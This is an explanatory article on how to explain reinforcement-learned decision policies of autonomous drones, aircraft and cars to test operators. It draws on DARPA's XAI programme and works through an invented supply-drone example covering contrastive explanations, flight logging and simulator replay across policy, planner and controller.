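# Explaining Reinforcement-Learned Decision Policies to Test Operators of Autonomous Systems

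## Test operators and learned decision policies

A test operator tests an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, aircraft, ship or car, to judge when and how to use it. Test operators know the field in which the vehicle will work, but not machine learning. Some of these vehicles act on a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. A computer can learn a policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The learned policy usually consists of the numerical weights of a neural network, so an operator who wants to know why a drone turned back at a river cannot look up the reason in the code. Research on explaining learned policies aims to provide that reason in terms the operator can use.

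The operator has to generalise from a few cases. For example, an operator might watch a drone fly twenty missions and complete nineteen, then have to report on how it will handle missions nobody has flown yet, perhaps at night or with a heavier load. The twenty flights support conclusions only about similar flights. To draw conclusions about different ones, the operator needs to know why the drone acted as it did. If it flew around a lake because of the wind over open water, it will probably fly around other windy lakes. But it may have avoided the lake because every lake in the training simulator was near the edge of the map, where flights were penalised. In that case, the operator has learned nothing about how the drone handles wind.

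Real test campaigns can be short. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flew 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights of an experimental jet that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. That is a small sample of the weather, targets and sensor faults that such an aircraft could meet. AI agents are also moving from one-off research aircraft to ordinary ones. In July 2026, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, with a human supervising (DARPA, 2026). A good record in a few tests may be weaker evidence for a learned policy than for a human pilot. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by a research team that DARPA funded, warns that many reinforcement-learned agents that seem to perform well are "extremely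 brittle".

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

On 10 August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) issued a call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that gave two examples of people who need explanations. One was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis algorithm. The other was the test operator of a newly developed autonomous system, who must understand its decisions to decide how to use it in future missions.

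The analyst's job is easier than the test operator's in one respect, because the analyst can watch a video clip that an algorithm flags, while the operator's decision concerns events that have not happened. The design documents do not settle that decision because, as DARPA stated in the call, operating conditions often differ from the original specifications, and people will find uses for a system that its designers never anticipated. Gunning (2016) drew the same contrast in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, in which the analyst decides which items to report and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate. The operator makes this decision with the help of an after-action review, a structured discussion after a mission of what was meant to happen, what happened and why.

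Gunning, who managed the programme, also listed six questions that a user might ask an AI system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. An explanation of a single decision can answer the first two. The next three require a picture of the system's behaviour across many conditions, which DARPA ranked in its call as the more advanced capability. DARPA considered error correction beyond the reach of most techniques of the time.

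DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), which answers bidders' questions, describes the user as an expert in the field of use but not in AI. Participants in the later evaluations were to have average expertise in the problem at hand. The document states that explanations should convey how uncertain the system is but need not persuade anyone, only offer "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". This standard is risky for a test operator because an understandable rationale can be false. An operator who will extrapolate from an explanation also needs it to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually caused the action.

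DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe how the agency organised it. From May 2017, eleven teams developed explainable systems in two areas, autonomy and data analysis, and six of them worked on autonomy. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, the developers demonstrated their systems on problems they chose themselves. DARPA planned to follow this with 30 months of evaluations, many of them experiments with human users. The autonomy problems used simulated vehicles, and DARPA accepted proposals on cars and other non-military systems as well as drones.

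Engineers outside defence have faced the same demand. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list system operators' wish for explainable policies among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. They consider it most pressing when a policy finds an unexpected way of controlling a system, because operators then have to work out whether it is a clever solution or a fault.

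### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the vehicle is in a state, a set of features such as position, battery charge and wind speed. The policy picks an action, the state changes, and the system receives a numerical reward. Chance may play a part, so the same action in the same state can lead to different new states. In the notation of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), a deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, π(a|s). A real vehicle rarely has access to its full state, so the policy must act on sensor readings.

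Training aims at a high return, the sum of all rewards from the present onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

A survey boat can collect a reading from a near buoy or sail on to a far one. The near buoy gives a reward of 2 at once and ends the trip. The far buoy gives 10 at the third step, and the two steps before it give nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, stopping at the near buoy has an action value of 2 and sailing on has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the boat sails on. With γ = 0.4, sailing on is worth only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so the boat stops at the near buoy. Only γ differs between the two cases. The boat's choice therefore depends partly on a value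 that an engineer set before training began and that an observer on shore could not guess.

The boat does not start out with these values. In Q-learning, a common training method, the system keeps an estimate of every action value and corrects it after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Let α be 1 and γ be 0.9, and let all estimates start at zero. On the first trip to the far buoy, only the last step earns a reward, so only its estimate rises, to 10. On the second trip, the estimate for the middle step rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the third, the estimate for the first step rises to 8.1. Until then, once the boat has tried the near buoy, the estimate for going there is higher, and the boat learns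 that the far buoy is better only because training includes some random actions. Each trip carries the value of the distant reward back one step, until it is part of a single number attached to an early action.

The boat's values fit in a small table, but a vehicle with cameras encounters too many states for one, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the action values, the policy or both. The reward is usually more complicated too. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of separate rewards, such as those for reaching a target quickly and for saving energy, and they note that the owners of a system often lack a clear idea of what they want to optimise. The weights influence every later decision, but a test operator cannot see them or the discount factor.

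### Why sequences are harder to explain than classifications

Many methods for explaining neural networks were developed for classification, in which a network assigns a label to an input, such as "truck" to an image. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy, like a classifier, turns a set of features into a single output, and that researchers have also explained policies with methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. Such a method might show that the wind reading influenced a drone's choice of route, but not what later gains or losses that choice could bring.

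Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the gap with a small grid world. An agent has to pick up a key of any colour and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. The agent moves right, and a user asks why. One correct answer is that the agent picked up the blue key earlier, and another is that the blue lock lies to the right. A third is that the route across the ice is faster and the agent's training favoured speed over safety. A list of influential features might include the key, but the key matters only because of the lock ahead, and the preference for speed is not a feature of the grid. That preference is the most valuable answer for a test operator because it suggests that the agent will take similar risks on other maps.

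A policy's actions also affect the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph does not alter the next. A drone that turns into a valley will be flying through it for the next ten minutes, and its later decisions may each be sensible given that turn. When such a flight ends badly, the decision that most needs explaining may have come long before anything visibly went wrong.

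A reviewer can check a classifier's output against labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of these labels, and two courses of action may be equally good. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use such a case to prove a limit on explanation. Their example system starts in a state with two actions, one leading to an upper state and the other to a lower state. In either state, one further action earns a reward of 2 and the other earns 1, without discounting. The best total is 2 either way, so both opening actions have an action value of 2, and someone who knows only that value cannot identify the system's expected path. Yau and colleagues conclude that when several policies are equally good, no method can reliably recover the expected future from the action values after training. Engineers have to record that information while the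 system learns.

The proof does not rule out simulation. An engineer who has the policy and a simulator can let the drone fly on from any state and see where it goes. But the simulation shows what would happen, which can differ from what the system learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early because its learned values overstated the chance of going over 21. Simulated hands, dealt at the true odds, would not reveal this error, so an operator who saw only those hands would have trouble understanding why the agent stopped early.

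Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining policies and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. An operator who starts from one odd action or one failed flight still has to judge the whole policy. Much of the research has also been done in settings unlike those of vehicles. Counterfactual explanations, for instance, describe a similar situation in which the system would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied them to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

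### Mission policy, planner and controller

In a working vehicle, the policy is rarely the only component that makes decisions. A common arrangement has three layers. The top layer is a mission policy, which makes decisions that an operator would recognise as choices, such as which route to take, which area to target or whether to turn back. A planner then turns the chosen goal into a path or a sequence of steps, usually by search or optimisation. For a drone this may be a list of waypoints that clears the terrain, and for a ship a course around other traffic. A controller turns the path into motor commands, such as thrust, steering or braking, and corrects errors when a gust or current pushes the vehicle off course. The mission policy may act a few times an hour, while the controller acts many times a second. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues put the time available for each decision in robot control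 on the order of milliseconds.

Any of the three layers may be learned, and the vehicle's behaviour does not show which. DARPA's call expected explanations to cover planning and control modules alongside learned policies. It noted that reinforcement learning might produce motor control as well as higher-level decisions, though DARPA was most interested in the latter. Saulières describes hierarchical systems in which a high-level policy learns to choose among low-level policies, each of which has learned one part of the task. In other systems, a planner sequences named steps and a learned policy carries out each one. A person can then read how the planner reached the mission decision, but not how the policy produced the movements that follow. An operator told only that "the drone uses reinforcement learning" could easily be wrong about which layer is opaque.

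### An invented example: the supply drone

In an invented example, a drone carries medical supplies from a depot to a field post on the far side of a mountain range. *Explaining autonomous drones* describes a similar task in COGLE, a research system in which autonomous drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. For each mission, users decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better to send. The risks vary with the terrain, the flight decisions and the mission's goals.

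Two routes lead to the invented field post. The ridge route is short but open to the wind. The valley route is longer and sheltered, but its steep walls interrupt radio contact. A mission policy chooses between the routes and can order the drone to turn back. Engineers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward that combined delivery, flight time, energy use and damage to the drone. Its inputs are the battery charge, the weight of the load, the measured wind and the delivery deadline. The planner, an ordinary search program, finds a path along the chosen route, and an ordinary controller flies the drone along it.

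The test operator has organised helicopter supply flights in the mountains for years but has never trained a neural network. During the test week, the drone usually takes the ridge route. One morning, with a light load and a wind the operator considers harmless, it takes the valley route and arrives late but intact. The policy may have given the wind more weight than the operator would have, the battery reading may have been low, or the planner may have found no safe path over the ridge, so that the drone fell back on the valley route. The unit that ordered the drone wants to fly it in winter, with heavier loads and over a different pass, and is waiting for the operator's answer.

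## Choosing between mission decisions and motor control

The operator of the supply drone can tell the unit to fly it in winter, to fly it only within limits, such as below a certain wind speed, or not to fly it. The choice of what to explain starts from this decision, because an explanation is useful if it could change the operator's answer. If the drone took the valley route because its policy gives a lot of weight to wind, the operator can expect more detours over a windier pass. Explaining why one rotor sped up slightly at 10:42 usually wouldn't change the operator's answer.

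In its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA prioritized mission decisions over motor control, although reinforcement learning can produce both. Gunning wanted explanations of decisions "relevant to the end user and the missions he/she needs to manage". In the slides for bidders, he excluded low-level motor control. DARPA was less strict in the question-and-answer sheet. When a bidder asked how fine-grained a visual explanation should be, it replied that this "depends on the situation" and that users should be able to drill down.

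### Why mission decisions come first

A controller that issues 20 commands a second issues 36,000 during a 30-minute flight. The same flight might contain ten mission decisions. An operator would need 50 hours to review every command at five seconds each, but only 50 minutes to review the mission decisions at five minutes each. According to *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), smooth control of real robots typically takes around 60 actions a second. At that rate, a controller would issue 108,000 commands in 30 minutes.

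The two levels also differ in vocabulary. Mission decisions concern routes, weather and deadlines, which the operator has dealt with for years. A motor command is a number, such as 62% thrust on the third rotor. This difference affects which foils an explanation can use. A foil is an action not taken, which the explanation compares with the action taken. At the fork between the routes, the drone can take the valley, take the ridge or turn back, so each choice has two foils. The foils for 62% thrust are all the other percentages, and an operator is unlikely to ask why the drone didn't use 61%.

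Motor control usually has a much shorter time horizon as well. Suppose a motor policy issues 20 commands a second and has a discount factor of 0.99. A reward five seconds away is 100 steps away, so it counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its value. A reward one minute away counts for about six millionths of its value. The policy's action values therefore contain almost no information about whether the medicine will arrive. If a mission policy had the same discount factor but made one decision every three minutes, a reward at the end of the flight, ten steps away, would still count for about 90% of its value.

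Finally, the operator can act on an explanation of a mission decision, for example by forbidding the ridge route above a certain wind speed or sending a different drone. Acting on an explanation of motor control would mean retuning the controller, which is an engineer's job.

### When motor control matters to an operator

These are good reasons to start with mission decisions, but not to exclude motor control altogether. How a vehicle moves can limit the missions it is fit for.

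Learned controllers often oscillate, meaning that their commands swing rapidly back and forth. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute this to policies that react too strongly to small changes in the state. They warn that it can wear out components, give users a poor experience and, in severe cases, cause safety problems. Oscillation can also waste energy. When Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained smoother policies for a quadrotor drone, its power consumption fell by almost 80%. An operator might notice this waste only through a mission decision, such as the drone turning back early. Explaining that decision as "The battery was low" would be correct but would omit the oscillation, which an engineer could fix.

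Another problem is saturation, in which an actuator such as a motor or rudder reaches its limit and cannot respond to a stronger command. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes flight-control experiments in which two learned controllers changed their commands almost as fast as the actuators allowed. A supply drone that needs nearly full thrust to cross the ridge with a light load may complete every test flight and still be unable to carry a heavier load in winter.

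The way a car brakes can restrict where it may be used, even if it always picks the right route. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that brakes half a second late covers another 10 metres before it begins to slow. Braking too hard is also dangerous. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotaxi system that learned to brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists, which increased the risk of rear-end collisions. An operator who knew of either fault could keep the cars off certain streets until engineers fixed it.

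A safety system may also take over from the policy. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes one that monitors more than 200 limits on the X-62A, the US Air Force's experimental jet. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the AI, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human pilot. The operator then needs to know which limit the aircraft approached, what brought it there, and that the safety system rather than the policy stabilised it. Operators may be able to set some limits themselves. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a test programme in April 2026 included safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users.

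Sometimes the decision is clear and only its execution is surprising. Aerospace America reports on test flights in 2025 in which AI agents flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. In one case the agent turned left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling, and the crew floated out of their seats. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points in the campaign, so this manoeuvre may have been rare. But an operator who plans to carry passengers or loose cargo needs to know about it.

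DARPA's idea of drilling down suits all these cases. The operator can begin with the mission decisions and turn to motor control when the flight data show unusual power use, little spare thrust, late or harsh braking, or a takeover. Methods for explaining motor control can also vary in scale. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) covers four scales, from a single sample to a controller's whole range of states.

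### Facts and foils

The question "Why did the drone take the valley route?" can have several meanings, depending on the alternative the operator has in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact and the event that did not happen the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, adopts these terms and illustrates them with a woman who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for both. As Rachum and colleagues explain, a good answer cites a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from that of the foil.

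The supply drone's choice of the valley route could have these foils:

- **The ridge route.** The answer might be the wind, if the policy expected it to damage the drone on the ridge.
- **Turning back.** Wind is no answer here, since it is also a reason to turn back. The answer might be that the battery held enough charge for the longer route.
- **Yesterday's choice of the ridge route.** The answer must be something that changed overnight, such as the wind reading or the weight of the load.

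The first two foils are other actions in the same situation, while the third is what the drone did in a different situation. Rachum and colleagues express both kinds of contrast as differences between probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the valley route a probability of 0.7 today and the ridge route 0.2. The contrast between the two routes is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the valley route had a probability of 0.1 yesterday, the contrast between the two days is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These numbers measure how strong a preference is but do not explain it. Reward decomposition can help explain it by splitting an action value into parts for delivery, time, energy and damage.

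An explanation is shorter when the question names a foil, the alternative to compare with what the agent did. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that have explicit goals and plans instead of a learned policy. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation of why it did so has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card instead, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one. If the user doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's method combines the answers for all the actions the agent could have taken instead.

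A test operator may well ask about an invalid foil. For example, if engineers never gave the drone the option of waiting at the depot for the wind to drop, no feature of the policy explains why it didn't wait. The design explains it, so the operator should ask the engineers.

It is less clear that contrastive explanations help people. Winikoff found some evidence that participants preferred them and that they increased trust and perceived understanding. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), a user study of reinforcement-learned policies, found that people often preferred complete explanations, and that complete explanations of reasonable size were never worse than contrastive ones.

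A contrastive answer also omits whatever the fact and the foil have in common, which gives test operators another reason for caution. If a heavy load makes both routes equally risky, the load will not appear in the explanation of why the drone chose one over the other, even though it is one of the things that will change in winter. A contrastive answer suits a single puzzling decision, but an operator who has to predict the drone's decisions on new missions also needs the factors it leaves out.

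### Policies with no explicit mission decision

Some vehicles have an end-to-end policy, a single network that turns sensor readings directly into steering and thrust. A drone with such a policy may still end up in the valley, but its log will contain only motor commands, with no entry for the decision to go there. Rachum and colleagues describe the same difficulty with overtaking, which no single action defines. The car has to change lanes, speed up and change back. One policy may begin 20 metres behind the other vehicle and another at 10, but people would call both manoeuvres overtaking.

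A useful foil has to last longer than one command. An action value assumes that the drone follows its policy from the next step on, and at 20 commands a second, the policy can correct a wrong command after a twentieth of a second. Steering left and steering right for one command will therefore usually have almost the same action value, even if the choice between valley and ridge matters a great deal.

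*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a way to build a foil, the alternative behaviour the user asks about. The fact, which is the behaviour being explained, can be one action, several consecutive actions or the entire policy. The method combines the learned action values with a second set of values that favours the actions the user asked about. The resulting foil policy follows the user's suggestion but may deviate where another action would yield more reward in the long run. An operator could ask what would have happened if the drone had kept heading for the ridge for two minutes, which is 2,400 commands. Someone still has to decide when the two minutes start, and the answer may depend on that choice.

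Hierarchical policies avoid some of this work because engineers can log each low-level policy that the high-level policy selects. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a "commander" policy selects one of three low-level policies for each simulated aircraft and does no steering. The commander in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acts only after a set time or when an event occurs, such as an aircraft coming within 5 kilometres of the edge of the map. The log of a flight is then a short list of decisions, each with a time and a few valid foils.

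Saulières notes that the original purpose of this design was to improve performance on tasks that divide into parts, not to explain policies. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes a highway-driving system whose two levels were trained separately so that the upper level would explore more widely. Of the 20 relevant works Saulières counts, 12 focus on interpretability.

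The name of a low-level policy can also mislead operators. A policy labelled "escape" does whatever its training rewarded, which may not be what an operator means by escaping. If the commander learned to choose among low-level policies that were already trained, it may choose "escape" because the alternatives are badly trained, not because the situation is dangerous.

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, propose a design between the two. Their network for a ground robot condenses laser-scanner readings into a compact summary, derives a "behavioural pattern" that is meant to be interpretable by a person, and then produces a motor command. However, the last stage receives the summary as well as the pattern, so the command can change while the pattern stays the same. An explanation that cites only the pattern may miss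 the cause. Imitating demonstrations speeds up early training, but Qin and Zhao argue that too much of it prevents meaningful patterns from forming, so they sharply reduced its weight after the first 20% of training.

### Five kinds of question

Besides choosing a level, the operator has to choose how much behaviour to explain. Rachum and colleagues combined the categories of three surveys into five targets of explanation and counted the papers on each. With questions about the supply drone added, these are:

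- **One action (105 papers).** Why did the drone take the valley route this morning?
- **A trajectory, meaning the course of one mission (11 papers).** Which decisions made this delivery late?
- **The whole policy (192 papers).** How does the drone choose between routes in general?
- **The objective (3 papers).** How much delay will it accept to avoid damage?
- **The course of learning (17 papers).** How did it come to avoid lakes?

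The counts are approximate because it is not always clear which question a paper answers. Rachum and colleagues also excluded work that mainly aims to build trust, verify safety or summarise policies. Even so, the distribution is a poor match for a test operator's work. A test flight produces a trajectory, but only 11 of the 328 entries concern trajectories. Only three concern objectives, although the most useful answer about the grid-world agent was that it preferred speed to safety.

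Rachum and colleagues argue that the five targets also miss patterns that appear only across many decisions. They imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice may be reasonable, and only the pattern needs explaining. Likewise, a drone that takes the long route on one calm day in ten may have a fault that no single flight reveals. They propose expressing such patterns as behaviour measures, which are numbers for how strongly a policy tends to behave in a certain way.

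All five targets can apply to either level. For instance, oscillation may be a property of a whole motor policy, while a takeover by the safety system requires examining one trajectory closely. The table gives a starting point for some questions an operator might ask.

| Operator's question | Level | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it take the valley route rather than the ridge route? | Mission decision | One action, with the other route as the foil |
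| Why did it take the valley route today but not yesterday? | Mission decision | One action, with yesterday's situation as the contrast |
| Which decision made the delivery late? | Mission decision | Trajectory: the choices that most affected the arrival time |
| In what wind and with what load will it turn back? | Mission decision | Whole policy, across the conditions expected in winter |
| Will it risk damage to meet a deadline? | Mission decision | Objective: the balance between the rewards |
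| Why does it avoid lakes even in calm weather? | Mission decision | Course of learning: what happened near lakes in training |
| Why does it use so much power on an easy route? | Motor control | Whole policy: how strongly the commands oscillate |
| Can it hold its course with a heavier load? | Motor control | Whole policy: how much thrust remains in reserve |
| Why did the safety system take over? | Motor control first, then the preceding mission decision | Trajectory: the limit approached and the commands before it |

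## Tracing an action through policy, planner and controller

The planner, rather than the policy, may have caused the supply drone's detour through the valley. In that case, an explanation of how the policy responds to wind would mislead the operator even if it were true. The operator has to find out which module caused the action before asking why it happened.

Cars pose the same problem with more modules. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical chain of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Any of these modules may contain learned networks, and each has hundreds of adjustable settings.

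### What to record

Tracing an action depends on records from inside the system. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study by the US Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends that virtually all AI-enabled and autonomous military systems have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD. It would collect, transmit and store data from tests, exercises and real missions. The study recommends that the US Department of Defense make BIRD a formal requirement as early in development as possible.

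The minimum is a record of the inputs a system received and the behaviour that followed. Porter and colleagues also want intermediate results recorded, because an error that shows up at the end may have started several modules earlier. They advise against recording this by hand. A tester might describe two mornings as "light load, calm wind" when the policy received wind readings of 3.8 and 4.3 metres a second and chose different routes. Anyone working from those notes would think the policy chose at random.

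For the supply drone, engineers would record data at each point where one module passes information to another:

| Point in the chain | What to record |
|---|---|
| Sensors to policy | The exact inputs, including any that were missing or out of date |
| Policy to planner | The chosen action, and the action values or probabilities of the alternatives |
| Planner to controller | The goal, map and constraints, the chosen path, and each rejected path with its cost or the constraint it broke |
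| Controller to motors | The commands, any limits they reached, and the distance between planned and actual position |
| Safety system | The safety margin, the blocked command, the substitute command and the rule that triggered the change |

The entries for the safety system follow the usual design of a safety filter, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes as combining a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a mechanism that determines when and how to apply them.

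All timestamps must come from one clock. If the planner's clock runs two seconds behind the policy's, the planner may seem to have rejected the ridge route before the policy chose it.

Small vehicles have limited storage and processor time for logging. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), which presents a replay system for drones and ground robots, reports that the full log of one common drone autopilot takes up 13.82 gigabytes a day. Flight software also gives log-writing a low priority. With two detailed logging options switched on, 85.6% of the entries from a real flight were missing, so a gap in the log is poor evidence that nothing happened.

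Choi and colleagues save storage space by running a mathematical model of the vehicle alongside the real one. The logger records little when the model predicts the vehicle's motion well. When the predicted and actual motion diverge, for instance in a gust, it records more often, up to once per control cycle. It always records discrete events, such as a changed setting. In their main example, their logs took up 0.17 gigabytes a day, compared with 4.04 for the autopilot's built-in logger.

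Testers also need legal access to the data. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary concerns have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers. Access also needs limits, because an adversary who can read the data could partly reconstruct how the system works, and one who can alter the data could corrupt later training or evaluation.

### Comparing the requested, planned and executed courses

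With such a log, an engineer can compare the course the policy requested, the course the planner produced and the course the drone flew. Suppose the policy outputs a waypoint 45 m from a radio mast on the ridge. The planner's clearance rule keeps every path at least 100 m from any structure, so the planner moves the path 55 m further out. A crosswind then pushes the drone another 5 m in the same direction. The drone passes 105 m from the mast and 60 m from the policy's waypoint.

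Of those 60 m, 55 come from the clearance rule and 5 from tracking error, the controller's deviation from the planned path. The two shifts add together because they are in the same direction. If the wind had blown towards the mast, the drone would have passed 50 m from the waypoint, and the tracking error would have hidden part of the planner's effect. Engineers therefore need to log positions as well as distances.

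An operator who saw only the flight might wrongly conclude that the policy has learned to keep well away from masts, which could be dangerous. If the unit cuts the clearance rule to 30 m so that the drone fits through a narrower pass in winter, the drone will fly 45 m from a similar mast, where the policy was always aiming, or 40 m if the wind pushes it toward the mast. Retraining the policy to fly closer to masts would have no effect under the old rule, because the planner moves every waypoint within 100 m of the mast out to the same path.

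When a planner sequences the steps and learned policies carry them out, the requested course comes from the planner. In some game-playing agents, learned networks guide a search at every step, so there is no single handover to record.

### Replaying the flight with one change

The comparison shows that the planner moved the path, but the reason could be the clearance rule or, say, an outdated map that puts the mast in the wrong place. To find out, engineers can replay the flight in a simulator and change one module or constraint at a time. For the invented flight, the results might be:

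| Change | Closest distance to the mast |
|---|---|
| None | 105 m |
| Clearance rule cut from 100 m to 30 m | 50 m |
| Controller replaced by one that tracks the path perfectly | 100 m |
| Policy's waypoint moved 10 m further from the mast | 105 m |

The clearance rule makes the largest difference, and a small change to the policy's waypoint makes none.

The unchanged replay has to come first, because a simulation can explain the flight only if it can reproduce it. When Choi and colleagues replayed a drone crash without the wind, the simulated drone did not crash. Few drones can measure every force that the environment exerts on them, so Choi and colleagues estimate the combined effect. They subtract the acceleration that the vehicle model predicts, given the motor commands, from the measured acceleration and apply the difference to the simulated drone.

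Feng and colleagues adapted replay to cars. In one case, an open-source driving system stopped a simulated car in the middle of a roundabout. The car didn't stop when they removed a red truck ahead of it, or when they kept the truck but raised a braking threshold in the software from 0.1 to 0.5. It still stopped when they changed the speed limit. The truck looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimated probability that the car should brake from nearly zero to about 0.2, above the original threshold.

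This result explains what caused the stop, but it does not show that 0.5 is a better threshold. At 0.5, the car might drive through a real red light that its camera captures poorly.

The same method can explain the actions of a car's motion planner by identifying the road user that triggered a manoeuvre and the setting that permitted it. One system in the study, Baidu's Apollo, has more than 1,100 settings, too many to test one by one. Feng and colleagues narrow the search by comparing an accident with a similar replay that ends safely:

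1. They score how much the messages between modules differ, from 0 for identical messages to 1 for completely different ones.
2. They look for sudden jumps in these scores.
3. They work backwards from the controller, linking a jump in one module to a jump in the next if it came at most three seconds earlier.
4. They search the settings of the module with the earliest linked jump.

The method was tested on 144 accidents of 12 types. In one type, the car wavered between overtaking and yielding until it was too late to stop.

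Feng and colleagues accept a change of settings as an explanation only if the car still behaves as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Without this condition, settings that keep the car parked would count as an explanation for every accident.

### When modules interact

Changing one thing at a time can give misleading results. Choi and colleagues describe a drone with a control setting that had been changed from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flew simple routes for days, then crashed when it made a sharp turn in a strong gust. In replay, either restoring the setting or removing the gust prevented the crash. An operator who tried only one of these changes might blame that factor alone, although the crash needed both.

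Replay can also miss every cause when two constraints overlap. Suppose the mast also has a no-fly zone with a radius of 100 m. Removing only the clearance rule or only the no-fly zone does not change the path, because the other constraint still applies. An engineer who tests one constraint at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the path.

The remedy is to test combinations of changes, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten possible changes give 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. To search for the smallest set of changes that prevents an accident, Choi and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising sets.

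Blaming whichever module first looks abnormal is also unsafe. In the drone crash, all the controllers became abnormal within a tenth of a second of the turn, according to MAYDAY, an earlier diagnostic tool. MAYDAY identified the position controller as the source of the fault, but the changed setting belonged to the velocity controller.

A change to one module also affects what the others receive later. With a looser clearance rule, the drone might reach the next fork with more battery left, and the policy might then choose another route. Engineers can run the replay twice, first with the policy's recorded decisions fixed, to isolate the planner's direct effect, and then with the policy free to respond.

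Training can make a policy depend on the clearance rule in a way that is hard to find by replaying one flight. If the rule was in force during training, waypoints 45 m from a mast never led to a collision, so the policy was not trained to avoid them. The rule explains where the drone flew, but the choice of waypoint is still evidence of a weakness in the policy.

### Asking the planner for the rejected plan

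A planner is usually easier to explain than a learned policy because engineers can read its goal, constraints and costs. They can also force the planner to include the foil and compare the new plan with the original.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turned this into a dialogue. They first gave 15 people three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. In about 90% of the 168, people asked why the plan contained one choice rather than another. Most often, they asked why a plan included an action at all.

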